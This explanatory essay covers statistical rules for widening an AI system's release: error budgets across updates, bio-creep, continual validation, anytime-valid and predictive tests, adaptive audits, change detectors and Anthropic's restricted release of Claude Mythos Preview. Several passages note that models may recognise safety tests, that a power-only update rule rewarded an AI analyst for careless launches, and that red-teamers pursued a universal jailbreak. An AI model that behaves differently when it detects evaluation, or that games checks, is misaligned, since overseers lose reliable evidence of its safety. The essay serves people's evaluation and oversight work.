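A clinical trial tests one fixed treatment, so every result is evidence about the same thing. But an AI system's harm rate can drift as its users change, even without an update. The developer may also replace the model, rewrite its instructions, add tools or adjust the safety filters, sometimes all within one stage. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) defines a version as everything that can change the system's decisions, including its prompts, tools, code and sampling settings.

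Suppose a developer logs 35,900 clean sessions, replaces the model, and logs another 1,000 clean sessions. The total of 36,900 crosses the expansion boundary at the 0.975 threshold, but nearly all of those sessions come from the old model. If the new model causes three harms per 10,000 sessions, there was still a 74 percent chance of seeing none in its 1,000 sessions.

A routine change to an AI system can greatly alter its error rate. Sun and colleagues cite a benchmark on which replacing a hypothesis-testing agent's Claude Sonnet 3.5 model with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the share of true null hypotheses it wrongly rejected from 8.2 percent to 78 percent.

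### Starting again gives every version another chance

The simplest response is to discard the old record after every change. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to this. Under it, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical.

Restarting keeps each version's evidence separate, but it does not limit the error over a series of versions. If every version is unsafe, and each independently passes with probability η, the chance that at least one of G versions passes is

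1 − (1 − η)^G.

With η at 5 percent and weekly updates, the chance grows quickly, though more slowly if only some of the updates are unsafe.

| Number of versions tested | At least one unsafe version passes, if all are unsafe | The same, if each has a one in five chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 52 | 93% | 41% |

A developer can exploit this without meaning to. Suppose a system's harm rate is exactly at the tolerance of one per 10,000 sessions, and after each harm the team makes a fix that leaves the rate unchanged, then restarts the count. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of reaching 30,000 clean sessions. The system will eventually pass, on average after 19 harms and 190,000 sessions.

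The developer can avoid this by restarting the count of clean sessions for the expansion boundary after an update, while keeping earlier harms in the record for the halting boundary. It would remove a harm from that record only with evidence that the update eliminated the cause.

### Small declines that add up

A series of approvals can also let a system get steadily worse even when every test gives the right answer, because each version can be slightly worse than the last but still within the permitted margin. Schumi and Wittes described this problem, known as bio-creep, for drugs.

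Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer proposing a long series of updates to a diagnostic model. The first version detects 78.8 percent of sick patients and correctly clears 78.7 percent of healthy ones. Each update is 2.5 percentage points worse than the version before it on one of these measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates with each update. The approval rule allows a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improves, so each update is acceptable compared with the previous version.

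When the rule compared each update only with the current version, it approved an average of about nine updates. The share of sick patients detected fell to 71.5 percent, raising the number missed per 1,000 from 212 to 285. The share of healthy patients cleared fell to 71.9 percent.

Comparing every update only with the original version prevents the system from falling below its starting point, but later improvements can still be lost. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. The final model scored 74.9 percent on both measures when updates were compared only with the original, and 79.9 percent when each update was compared with all previously approved versions.

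That stricter rule tests a new version against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each set of tests uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the tests fall outside the window. With an unlimited window, the allowance would shrink until almost no new version could pass. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

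The protection slows improvement somewhat. When every proposal was a large improvement, the strict rule reached almost the same final performance as the lenient one, but it averaged 75.3 percent over the whole period, compared with 77.0 percent for the lenient rule.

The strict rule also depends on stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues made the models' ranking change over time, the rule ended with a model that scored 63 percent, although the original would have scored 77 percent by then. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution.

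For an AI release, the fixed tolerance limits how far bio-creep can go but still leaves room for decline. If a system starts at a fifth of the tolerated harm rate and each update raises its rate by 20 percent, the ninth update exceeds the tolerance. To catch such small steps, the developer would have to compare versions directly. Ruling out a 20 percent increase, with 5 percent error and 80 percent power when the versions are equally safe, requires data on about 740 harms. At one harm per 50,000 sessions, that is 37 million sessions, so for rare harms the developer has to rely on the fixed tolerance.

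### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues propose a way to limit the error over an unlimited number of updates. They study AI analysts, which are agents that analyse data and make a decision such as whether to launch a product feature. A type I error is a decision to launch a feature that brings no improvement. Their method, continual validation, treats each proposed update as follows:

1. Freeze the new version, so that nothing in it can change during the test.
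2. Simulate new datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, under a range of scenarios. If the version uses a new kind of information, add scenarios that vary it.
3. Run the version on these datasets and calculate an upper confidence bound on its error rate in each scenario.
4. Deploy the version only if every bound is low enough. Otherwise, keep the current one.

The confidence required rises with each update. If δ is the permitted probability of ever deploying a version whose error rate is too high, the share for update number r is

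δ_r = 6δ/(π²r²).

These shares add up to δ however many updates there are. Sun and colleagues first set aside a small part of δ for checking a standard analysis that they use as a reference. They set δ at 0.5 percent and require an error rate of at most 4.52 percent in every scenario. This keeps the error rate of each later decision to at most 5 percent, even with the small chance that a bad version gets through.

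The guarantee holds even if the AI system proposes its own updates and learns from earlier rejections, because each update is tested on new data. A fixed benchmark doesn't offer this protection, because in the extreme case an update could give the right answer on every stored dataset and no others.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two analysts, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing ten updates in each of 20 runs. One analyst decided whether a test drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as a reference drug, and the other decided whether to launch product features. Their error rates reached 0.098 and 0.183 without validation, but were at most 0.045 and 0.044 with continual validation. The final versions had 82 and 96 percent of the power of an ideal rule that could measure each version's error rate.

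For the product analyst, approving updates because they improved performance was worse than not checking them at all. Under that rule, its error rate exceeded 5 percent in 95 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent of runs without validation, and reached 81.7 percent in the worst case. An analyst that launches more features will launch more of the good ones, so a test that measures only power favors one that launches features carelessly. A developer that selects updates by user satisfaction could make the same mistake if users like answers that take more risks.

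One rejected update would have checked the product data every day, raising the error rate to 0.17. After the rejection, the model proposed a boundary much like O'Brien and Fleming's, with an early launch only on very strong evidence and an adjusted threshold on the last day.

### What continual validation would need for harm in open use

The experiments validate AI data analysts on simulated null cases but do not test whether the method can limit harm to the public. Even within data analysis, the guarantee covers only the scenarios simulated for validation. When Sun and colleagues tested the drug analyst on 690 other scenarios, up to 24 had error rates above 5 percent, and the highest was 5.8 percent.

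To apply the method to harm, a developer would need simulated users who behave like real ones, including those who find uses nobody planned for, and a way to recognise every harm. The programmer of a simulated drug study sets the true effect and so can tell which decisions are wrong, but a simulated conversation about medicine has no preset answer, and the harm may depend on what the user does next. Sun and colleagues also assume that a version cannot tell simulated studies from real ones, which is doubtful for models that recognise safety tests.

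The method does have one advantage for a growing release, because it requires the error rate to be low in every scenario, not just on average. If the harm rate is below the tolerance both for everyday requests and for long autonomous tasks, the overall rate stays below the tolerance when the mix of the two changes.

A developer could also divide the error budget this way when testing on real sessions, because the division does not depend on simulation. Suppose the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of ever expanding an unsafe version, and tests each version once on new sessions. The first update could pass with at most 3 harms in 85,000 sessions, and the 52nd with at most 8 in 280,000. A version with a fifth of the tolerated harm rate would pass either test about 90 percent of the time. A popular service can manage the growth in sessions, but a version exactly at the tolerated rate would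 cause an average of 28 harms if the 52nd test ran to its end. A faithful simulation is worth considerable effort because no real users would suffer those harms.

Some updates may need no new test. Sun and colleagues show that if an analyst can only choose from a fixed set of procedures, a developer can validate the rule "reject if any of them rejects", and the result holds whichever model makes the choice. Similarly, an agent with no means of sending payments cannot send a wrong one, even after its model is replaced.

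### Borrowing evidence from the previous version

Starting from zero after every update also wastes evidence. If a developer corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, the 30,000 clean sessions before the correction are still informative. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, calculate how much an old record should count if the new version is probably no worse. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which means finding the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

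Let θ be the assessor's confidence, held separately for each version, that its harm rate is at most some very low value ε. Let φ be the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and p the tolerance. After n_A clean sessions with the old version and n_B with the new, the probability of a clean record is L(x, y) = (1 − x)^(n_A) (1 − y)^(n_B), where x and y are the two harm rates. If φ is greater than θ, θ is above one half, and the old version might be flawless, the lowest justified confidence in the new version is S/(S + U + V), where S, U and V are the weights of three possible situations:

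- Both versions are very safe: S = (φ + θ − 1) × L(ε, ε).
- The old version is flawless and the new one just unacceptable: U = (1 − φ) × L(0, p).
- Both versions are just unacceptable: V = (φ − θ) × L(p, p).

A clean record from the old version makes V smaller, but it cannot rule out a flawless system that the update has spoiled.

Suppose the tolerance is one harm per 10,000 sessions, and the developer is 90 percent confident that each version causes at most one harm per million sessions and 95 percent confident that the update did no damage. The table shows how many clean sessions the new version needs before the developer can be 95 percent confident that its harm rate is below the tolerance.

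| Clean sessions with the old version | Clean sessions needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| Not used | 7,500 |
| 10,000 | 4,400 |
| 30,000 | 1,900 |
| 100,000 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,200 |

The last two rows follow from the least favourable prior, although it seems absurd that a longer clean record should increase the requirement. A million clean sessions make it more likely that the old version was flawless, and the stated beliefs don't rule out the new version being bad in exactly that case. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a prior. They advise assessors to check whether their evidence supports a further belief that would exclude it, but not to choose beliefs to get a better result.

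In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an example in which a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. Their assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one per 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the confidence that the summer rate is below one per 1,000 is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, and further winter driving adds little. Salako and colleagues' formulas give lower figures for the same inputs, about 83 and 85 percent. The car itself does not change in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

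Like any Bayesian guarantee, this one holds only for someone who shares the stated beliefs. If the assumption of "no worse than before" is false, the reduced requirement offers little protection. For example, if the update raised the harm rate to three per 10,000 sessions, the new version would still have a 56 percent chance of completing the 1,900 clean sessions required after the old version's 30,000. It would have a 10 percent chance of completing 7,500 clean sessions, and about one chance in 8,000 of completing 30,000.

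The developer's confidence in an update should depend on what changed. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can only increase protection, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have. A filter that can only block an AI system's outputs is similar, provided that refusals cannot cause serious harm. Bug fixes warrant less confidence because they sometimes introduce new bugs, and Salako and colleagues would base the confidence level on how often past fixes made similar systems worse. Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, so the developer would struggle to justify 95 percent confidence.

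### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have a procedure for software that changes after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets a manufacturer submit a plan along with its device. The plan has three parts, which cover the specific future changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks of making them separately and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking for authorisation again. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

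The guidance recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the most recent version, which makes bio-creep harder, although Feng and colleagues would also include the approved versions in between. It also recommends keeping test data separate from training data, and one of its example questions is how the manufacturer will avoid bias if it reuses test data. The FDA suggests that manufacturers promise in the plan that if a change fails its test and they cannot resolve the failure, they will record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

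It does not set an error budget for all the changes together. A manufacturer could meet its criteria for each update at a 5 percent error rate and still accumulate the risk shown in the first table.

The plan also covers only the changes it names. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable, to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release the new version if it meets the planned criteria. But if retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise that ability. An AI developer could make the same distinction, releasing small updates under the existing plan but starting again with a limited group when an update adds a new capability. General-purpose models make this harder because their developers may not know in advance which abilities an update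 will add.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess their risks, test them before approval and monitor them afterwards. RAPS reported in *GenAI* that the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) assume in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that the system will keep changing while doctors use it. They object to "linear" deployment, in which developers finish a system before it reaches the hospital, calling it "a poor fit for the emerging paradigm of interactive, adaptive, multi-agent AI systems" in a passage quoted in DHInsights' *Hospitals ditching “set it, forget it” AI tools* (2025). DHInsights adds that cost and practical obstacles still hinder continuously adapting tools.

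If a hospital randomises patients between ordinary care and care with an AI system that changes every month, the result measures the benefit of the whole programme of updates rather than that of a single fixed version. The hospital may want to know this before it signs a long contract. But the average over twelve versions could be good even if one of them was harmful, and it is weak evidence about the thirteenth. A developer that releases a system this way would still need a halting boundary for the version in use and a test for each update before that update reaches more people.

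## Do tests that are valid at any stopping time repair the guarantee?

With a flat prior and a posterior threshold of 0.95, a system whose harm rate is exactly at the tolerance passes 9.4 percent of the time by the third look, and it would almost certainly pass eventually if the developer kept extending the stage. An anytime-valid test can hold the chance of passing such a system at 5 percent however long the stage runs, and it needs only slightly more data than a Bayesian boundary calibrated for three looks. The developer also needs a change detector, because the anytime-valid test offers no protection if the harm rate rises after access has been widened.

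### Betting against the null hypothesis

A hypothetical bettor believes the system is safe and starts with one unit of money. Before each session, the bettor places a bet that pays a little if the session is harmless and costs a lot if it causes harm. The null hypothesis is that the chance of harm is at or above the tolerance, and the odds ensure that nobody can expect to gain if that is true. If the bettor becomes rich anyway, the null hypothesis is probably false.

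Statisticians call this kind of running wealth an e-process. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define it as a quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. If the null hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality then gives

Pr(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

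To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The expected wealth on stopping is at most 1. Since wealth is never negative, its expected value is also at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, so that probability cannot exceed α. For a 5 percent error rate, the developer expands when the wealth reaches 20.

The simplest bet is a likelihood ratio, which compares the tolerance with a named alternative. Suppose the tolerance is one harm per 10,000 sessions and the alternative is one per 50,000. After each session, the developer multiplies the wealth by the outcome's probability under the alternative divided by its probability at the tolerance. A harmless session increases the wealth by 0.008 percent, and a harm reduces it by 80 percent. If the system is exactly at the tolerance, with 9,999 harmless sessions for every harm, the gains and losses balance on average.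 If the system is worse, the developer loses on average.

After t × 10,000 sessions with x harms, the wealth is very nearly

W = 0.2^x × e^(0.8t).

After 30,000 clean sessions, the likelihood ratio is e^2.4, or 11.0, which is below the required 20. It reaches 20 after 37,400 clean sessions, and each harm adds another 20,100 clean sessions to the requirement.

| Rule | Sessions needed with 0, 1 or 2 harms | False expansion at the tolerance, by the third chance | If the stage has no end | Chance of passing by the third chance at a fifth of the tolerance |
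|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior above 0.95 | 30,000; 47,500; 63,000 | 9.4% | approaches 100% | 89% |
| Posterior above 0.975 | 36,900; 55,800; 72,300 | 4.9% | approaches 100% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio above 20 | 37,400; 57,600; 77,700 | 4.2% | 5% | 83% |

The likelihood-ratio test needs a quarter more clean sessions than the 0.95 boundary, but only slightly more than the 0.975 boundary. It also lets the developer continue after a third harm without recalculating anything. A system whose harm rate is a fifth of the tolerated rate will eventually pass, after 62,700 sessions on average.

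The developer pays for this flexibility by having to choose an alternative, and a poor choice costs power.

| Alternative harm rate | Clean sessions needed | Extra sessions for each harm | Average sessions to pass, if the alternative is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | 30,000 | can never pass | 30,000 |
| A tenth of the tolerance | 33,300 | 25,600 | 44,700 |
| A fifth | 37,400 | 20,100 | 62,700 |
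| Half | 59,900 | 13,900 | 195,300 |

In the first row, the bettor stakes everything on every session, so a single harm leaves nothing to bet with. That row also reproduces the rule of three. If the true harm rate is half the tolerance but the developer bets on a rate of a fifth of the tolerance, gains and losses almost cancel, and when the system passes depends on luck.

### When a Bayes factor gives the same protection

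A developer that is unsure which alternative to choose can split the starting money among bets on several alternatives. The total wealth is then a weighted average of likelihood ratios. This average is also a Bayes factor (the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another), and the weights are the prior over alternatives. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, note that a likelihood-ratio test can cover a range of alternatives only with such a prior, which in effect makes the test Bayesian.

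If the developer spreads the money evenly over all harm rates between zero and the tolerance, the wealth after t × 10,000 clean sessions is (e^t − 1)/t. The wealth is 6.4 after 30,000 clean sessions and reaches 20 after 45,100. Each bet loses on average if the true rate is above the tolerance, so the 5 percent limit holds for every unsafe rate.

A Bayesian can get the same protection with a different prior. If the prior puts half its probability on a harm rate exactly at the tolerance and spreads the other half evenly below it, a Bayes factor of 20 corresponds to a posterior probability of 20/21, or 0.952, that the system is safe. A boundary at 0.952 is therefore anytime-valid with this prior. The same is not true of a boundary at 0.95 with the flat prior, because the flat prior puts no probability on that exact rate.

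The protection disappears if the developer also averages over a prior for unsafe rates. Suppose this prior is spread evenly over rates from one to ten harms per 10,000 sessions. Most of those rates would produce a harm quickly, so a short clean record makes the null hypothesis look very unlikely. The Bayes factor reaches 20 after only 11,700 clean sessions, and a system exactly at the tolerance has a 31 percent chance of getting that far without a harm. The 5 percent limit still holds on average over the assumed unsafe rates, but not for each of them. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives the general requirement. A null hypothesis that covers many distributions is called composite, and a valid test of it can be no more favourable than the least favourable of a set of tests, each valid for one of those distributions.

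Choosing the alternative after seeing the data also removes the protection. After 30,000 clean sessions, a developer could declare that it had been betting on no harm at all and claim a wealth of 20. If a harm had occurred, it would have named a different alternative. The developer can use earlier sessions to choose each bet, but it must place the bet before it knows the outcome of the session it is betting on.

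### Stopping a planned test early

A sequential likelihood-ratio test has less power than a test designed for one analysis at a fixed sample size. Koning and van Meer give an example with 100 measurements in which the fixed test detects a real effect 91 percent of the time and the sequential test 79 percent. If the sequential test has to estimate the size of the effect from the data as they arrive, its power is 47 percent.

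They show that a developer can avoid this loss if it is willing to fix a maximum sample size. The developer starts from an ordinary test at that size and tracks the probability, given the data so far, that the test will reject the null hypothesis if that hypothesis is true. This probability starts at the permitted error rate and does not rise on average under the null hypothesis. It ends at 1 if the planned test rejects and at 0 if it does not.

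Holmes and Walker turn this into a stopping rule. They reject the null hypothesis as soon as the predicted probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95. To compensate for the extra chances to reject, they make the final test slightly stricter, for example with an error rate of 4.75 percent instead of 5 percent. The forecast resembles the predictive probability that Pfizer used for futility, but Pfizer drew the future data from the posterior. Holmes and Walker assume the null hypothesis when they simulate future data, so their error rate does not depend on a prior.

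In Holmes and Walker's main simulation, the fixed test had 90 percent power with 500 observations. The predictive test had 91 percent power with a maximum of 510, and a representative e-process test had 44 percent. When the effect was real, the predictive test typically needed about a fifth fewer observations. Holmes and Walker also reanalysed a stroke trial with 19,397 participants. The predictive test would have stopped the comparison of aspirin with no aspirin 7 months into a 15-month analysis, and the conclusion would have been the same.

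Stopping early saves less testing when harms are rare. Suppose the planned test observes 63,700 sessions and allows at most two harms, so that a system with exactly the tolerated harm rate has a 4.75 percent chance of passing. If no harms occur, the predicted probability of passing reaches 0.95 only after 55,500 sessions, because the calculation assumes that the remaining sessions will produce harms at the tolerated rate. The likelihood-ratio test could have stopped after 37,400. But by 63,700 sessions, it passes a system with a fifth of the tolerated rate only 71 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the predictive test. A developer should therefore prefer the predictive test if the stage has a firm size limit, and the likelihood-ratio test if the stage can be extended.

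### An audit that runs two tests

So far, the sessions have come from ordinary use. An auditor looks for trouble instead, and chooses each case in light of the previous results. Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to draw conclusions from such a search by testing two opposing null hypotheses:

- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. A failure mode is a group of inputs, making up at least a set share of use, on which average performance is below a required level.
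- The auditor's null hypothesis is that this auditor's way of choosing cases will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases.

Rejecting the first null hypothesis means the system has a failure mode, and rejecting the second means it has passed this audit. The audit ends when the wealth in either test exceeds 1/α. The audit needs no correction for running two tests, because the two null hypotheses cannot both be true.

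Zhou and colleagues compare these two limits with the efficacy and futility boundaries of a clinical trial. In a release, finding a failure mode would be a reason to halt and passing the audit a reason to expand.

The search for a failure mode can end quickly. Suppose the required accuracy is 85 percent and the auditor bets that the system's accuracy in some group is 50 percent. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, so three wrong answers in a row are enough to end the search. A pass takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can have more power than its error rate, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still succeed.

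The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated systems that did badly in chemistry. Auditors that learned where to look found the failures much more often than those that sampled evenly across subjects or chose their strategy beforehand. An auditor that already knew where the failures were needed only 15 to 25 cases.

The second experiment audited a language model that extracted information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes. Across 28 categories, such as housing and substance use, the model agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. Eleven categories fell below the required 83 percent. The adaptive auditor was not given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

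The auditors with fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, because the tests had rejected only the claim that those particular auditors would find a failure. That claim is easier to reject when the auditor is weaker. A pass certifies the system itself only if the auditor would eventually converge on a failing group whenever one existed, and even then the proof requires the budget to grow without limit. When the simulated system had no failure mode, the better auditors needed more cases to pass it, as a more demanding audit should.

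A developer could use this method to search for weaknesses before each expansion, but not to replace the harm-rate test. The target groups in the experiments made up at least 5 percent of inputs and had accuracy below about 85 percent. A search at that scale would miss a severe harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions unless the auditor could find the inputs that cause it.

### What the guarantee still depends on

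Anytime-valid tests remove the need for a fixed schedule of looks, and their error limits do not depend on a correct prior. The likelihood-ratio test also does not require independent sessions or a constant harm rate. Its null hypothesis is that the chance of harm in every session, given everything before it, was at least the tolerance. Holmes and Walker's method, by contrast, requires a fixed maximum sample size and a null hypothesis from which the developer can simulate the remaining data.

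All these methods still need a complete record of outcomes. If the grader misses half the harms, the bettor keeps money it should have lost. If harms take a month to surface, the developer has to wait a month to settle each bet, or it will count losses as gains.

Dropping the assumption of independence also gives less protection than it seems to. If harms come in bursts of five, as before, and the average rate is exactly at the tolerance, each session between bursts has only a one in 50,000 chance of starting a new one. The system therefore has a 47 percent chance of completing 37,400 clean sessions and passing. Such a pass is technically not an error, because most sessions did carry less than the tolerated risk, and the null hypothesis was false. A developer that cares about the average still has to count each burst as one incident.

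The same caution applies after an update. The wealth a test accumulates is evidence only about the version tested, so the test has to start again from one unit for each new version.

For the pilot whose users are safer than the public, an anytime-valid test also can't establish whether expansion is safe. It limits the error only for the conditional harm rates during data collection, and the calculation doesn't account for the people who arrive after the expansion.

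### A low average can hide a rising rate

Developers often want to know how large the harm rate is, as well as whether it passes a test. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value at their time. The developer can therefore look whenever it likes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a type that remains valid when the risk changes over time. It then estimates the running average, which after n sessions is

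(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n,

where rᵢ is the risk in session i.

The running average responds slowly after a long safe period. Suppose a system causes one harm per 50,000 sessions over its first million sessions, and the rate then jumps to three per 10,000. The running average does not reach the tolerance of one per 10,000 until another 400,000 sessions have passed. Those sessions produce about 120 harms, although the tolerance would have allowed 40. These figures assume that the developer knows the average exactly. A developer using a confidence sequence would have to wait even longer to be sure that the average was too high.

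Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show the same delay in an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They monitored a small language model as it answered questions, and from step 200 they gave it harder ones that it was likely to get wrong. The running average of its errors passed the tolerated level at step 280, but the monitor didn't raise the alarm until about step 500.

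### Detecting a change

A change detector looks for a recent rise by starting a new bettor at every session. Each begins with one unit and bets that the harm rate has gone up. The bettors who started during the safe period lose most of their money, but those who start near the change become rich. In the Shiryaev–Roberts version, the detector adds up everyone's wealth. If L is the likelihood ratio for the latest session, the total changes by

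new total = (1 + old total) × L.

Another version, CUSUM, follows only the richest bettor. Both raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold.

Because a new unit of money arrives at every session, the total will eventually reach any threshold, even if nothing has changed. A change detector therefore cannot limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It instead guarantees a minimum average time before the first false alarm, which is 1 million sessions for a threshold of 1 million. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar result from 1971. If a developer starts a new test at every observation, and each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least 1/δ observations.

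Suppose the bettors test the tolerated rate of one harm per 10,000 sessions against a rate three times as high. Each harm triples every bettor's wealth, and each harmless session reduces it by 0.02 percent. If the rate jumps to three per 10,000 after a long clean period and harms arrive at an even pace, the alarm sounds as follows.

| Guaranteed average time before a false alarm | Harms after the change before the alarm | Sessions after the change |
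|---|---|---|
| 100,000 sessions | 5 | 16,700 |
| 1 million sessions | 10 | 33,300 |
| 10 million sessions | 15 | 50,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms means five more harms occur before the alarm. Even the slowest of these detectors raises the alarm long before the running average would reach the tolerance, because it gives little weight to the million safe sessions.

The detector in this example monitors only the rate of recorded harms. But *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the change may be in the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the way users give feedback, or its rules for refusing requests. A developer cannot list in advance every way millions of conversations might change.

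Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor learn what to look for. Before each new text or image arrives, the bettor uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed and bets on that guess. A separate sample from before the change shows what to expect without one. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large sample, but in their tests 30 examples were enough.

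They tried the method on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds, and clinical notes that an AI system had drafted from doctors' appointments at the University of California, San Francisco. In the clinical data, the change was a known update to the drafting model. Detectors that learned what to look for found it faster than those with a fixed target. One version, which used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes, also helped explain the change. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material, and many of them said the notes had improved. A change detector can raise an alarm over an improvement, so a developer that used one as a halting boundary would sometimes halt a release because the system had improved.

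### Monitoring for harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor to ignore harmless changes. It raises an alarm only when the lower confidence limit for the running average of errors exceeds the upper limit for the original error rate by more than a tolerance. In one experiment, they distorted handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently raised the error rate by the 10 percentage points that would justify an alarm, although a person would hardly notice the shift. In another, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently caused a harmful loss of performance.

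Their method needs the correct answer for at least some of the cases, and people have to supply it. Zhang and colleagues reduce that work by combining a few human labels with many from another model. They estimate the risk as

average risk according to the model's labels + average correction found on the human-labelled cases.

The correction removes the model's bias on average, so the false-alarm limit holds even if the model labels poorly. Accurate model labels make the estimate more precise. With one human label and 15 model labels at each step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone. The average alarm time ranged from step 528 with the weakest labelling model to step 461 with the strongest. Most of these experiments allowed a 25 percent probability of a false alarm, which is high for a rule that withdraws a product but reasonable for one that calls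 for a review.

This approach would partly correct for a grader that misses harms, since reviewers could check a random sample of sessions and adjust the estimate. But the adjustment is very imprecise when harms are rare. If the grader misses half of all harms and the true rate is one per 10,000 sessions, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random sessions, on average, to find one missed harm.

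Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use no labels after deployment. They train a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors, and track how often it predicts one. The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In their tests, it explained less than 30 percent of the variation in errors but identified between 40 and 90 percent of the large ones.

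The false-alarm guarantee then also requires that cases wrongly flagged as large errors do not become more common after deployment. The monitor can miss real harm if errors increase on inputs that look the same as before, as in Solozobov's fraud experiment.

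## What do AI developers use now to decide on a wider release, and who should apply a rule?

Developers already release some of their most powerful systems in stages, but they use judgement to decide when to widen access. They compare a model's capabilities with thresholds, add safeguards, give selected partners access and ask experts whether the result is safe enough. Most of those thresholds are expressed in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used terms such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

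### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw worrying early signs while training Claude Mythos Preview, so it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely from 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for cyber defence, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and says that more than 40 other organisations also got access.

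Anthropic's written policy for such risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, one of which is AI compressing two years of research progress into one. Specialists document the evidence, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. But according to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from this policy. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and reports from its own staff.

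The condition for wider access was that safeguards had to prevent misuse reliably. On 9 June Anthropic judged that they did and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to partners, but separate AI classifiers pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

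The rule of three gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. If testers are equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in every hour of testing, finding none in 1,000 hours rules out, at 95 percent confidence, a rate above about one per 330 hours. Attackers with a few thousand hours between them could still find one. Anthropic expected this, and aimed to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that they could be caught before anyone used them at scale.

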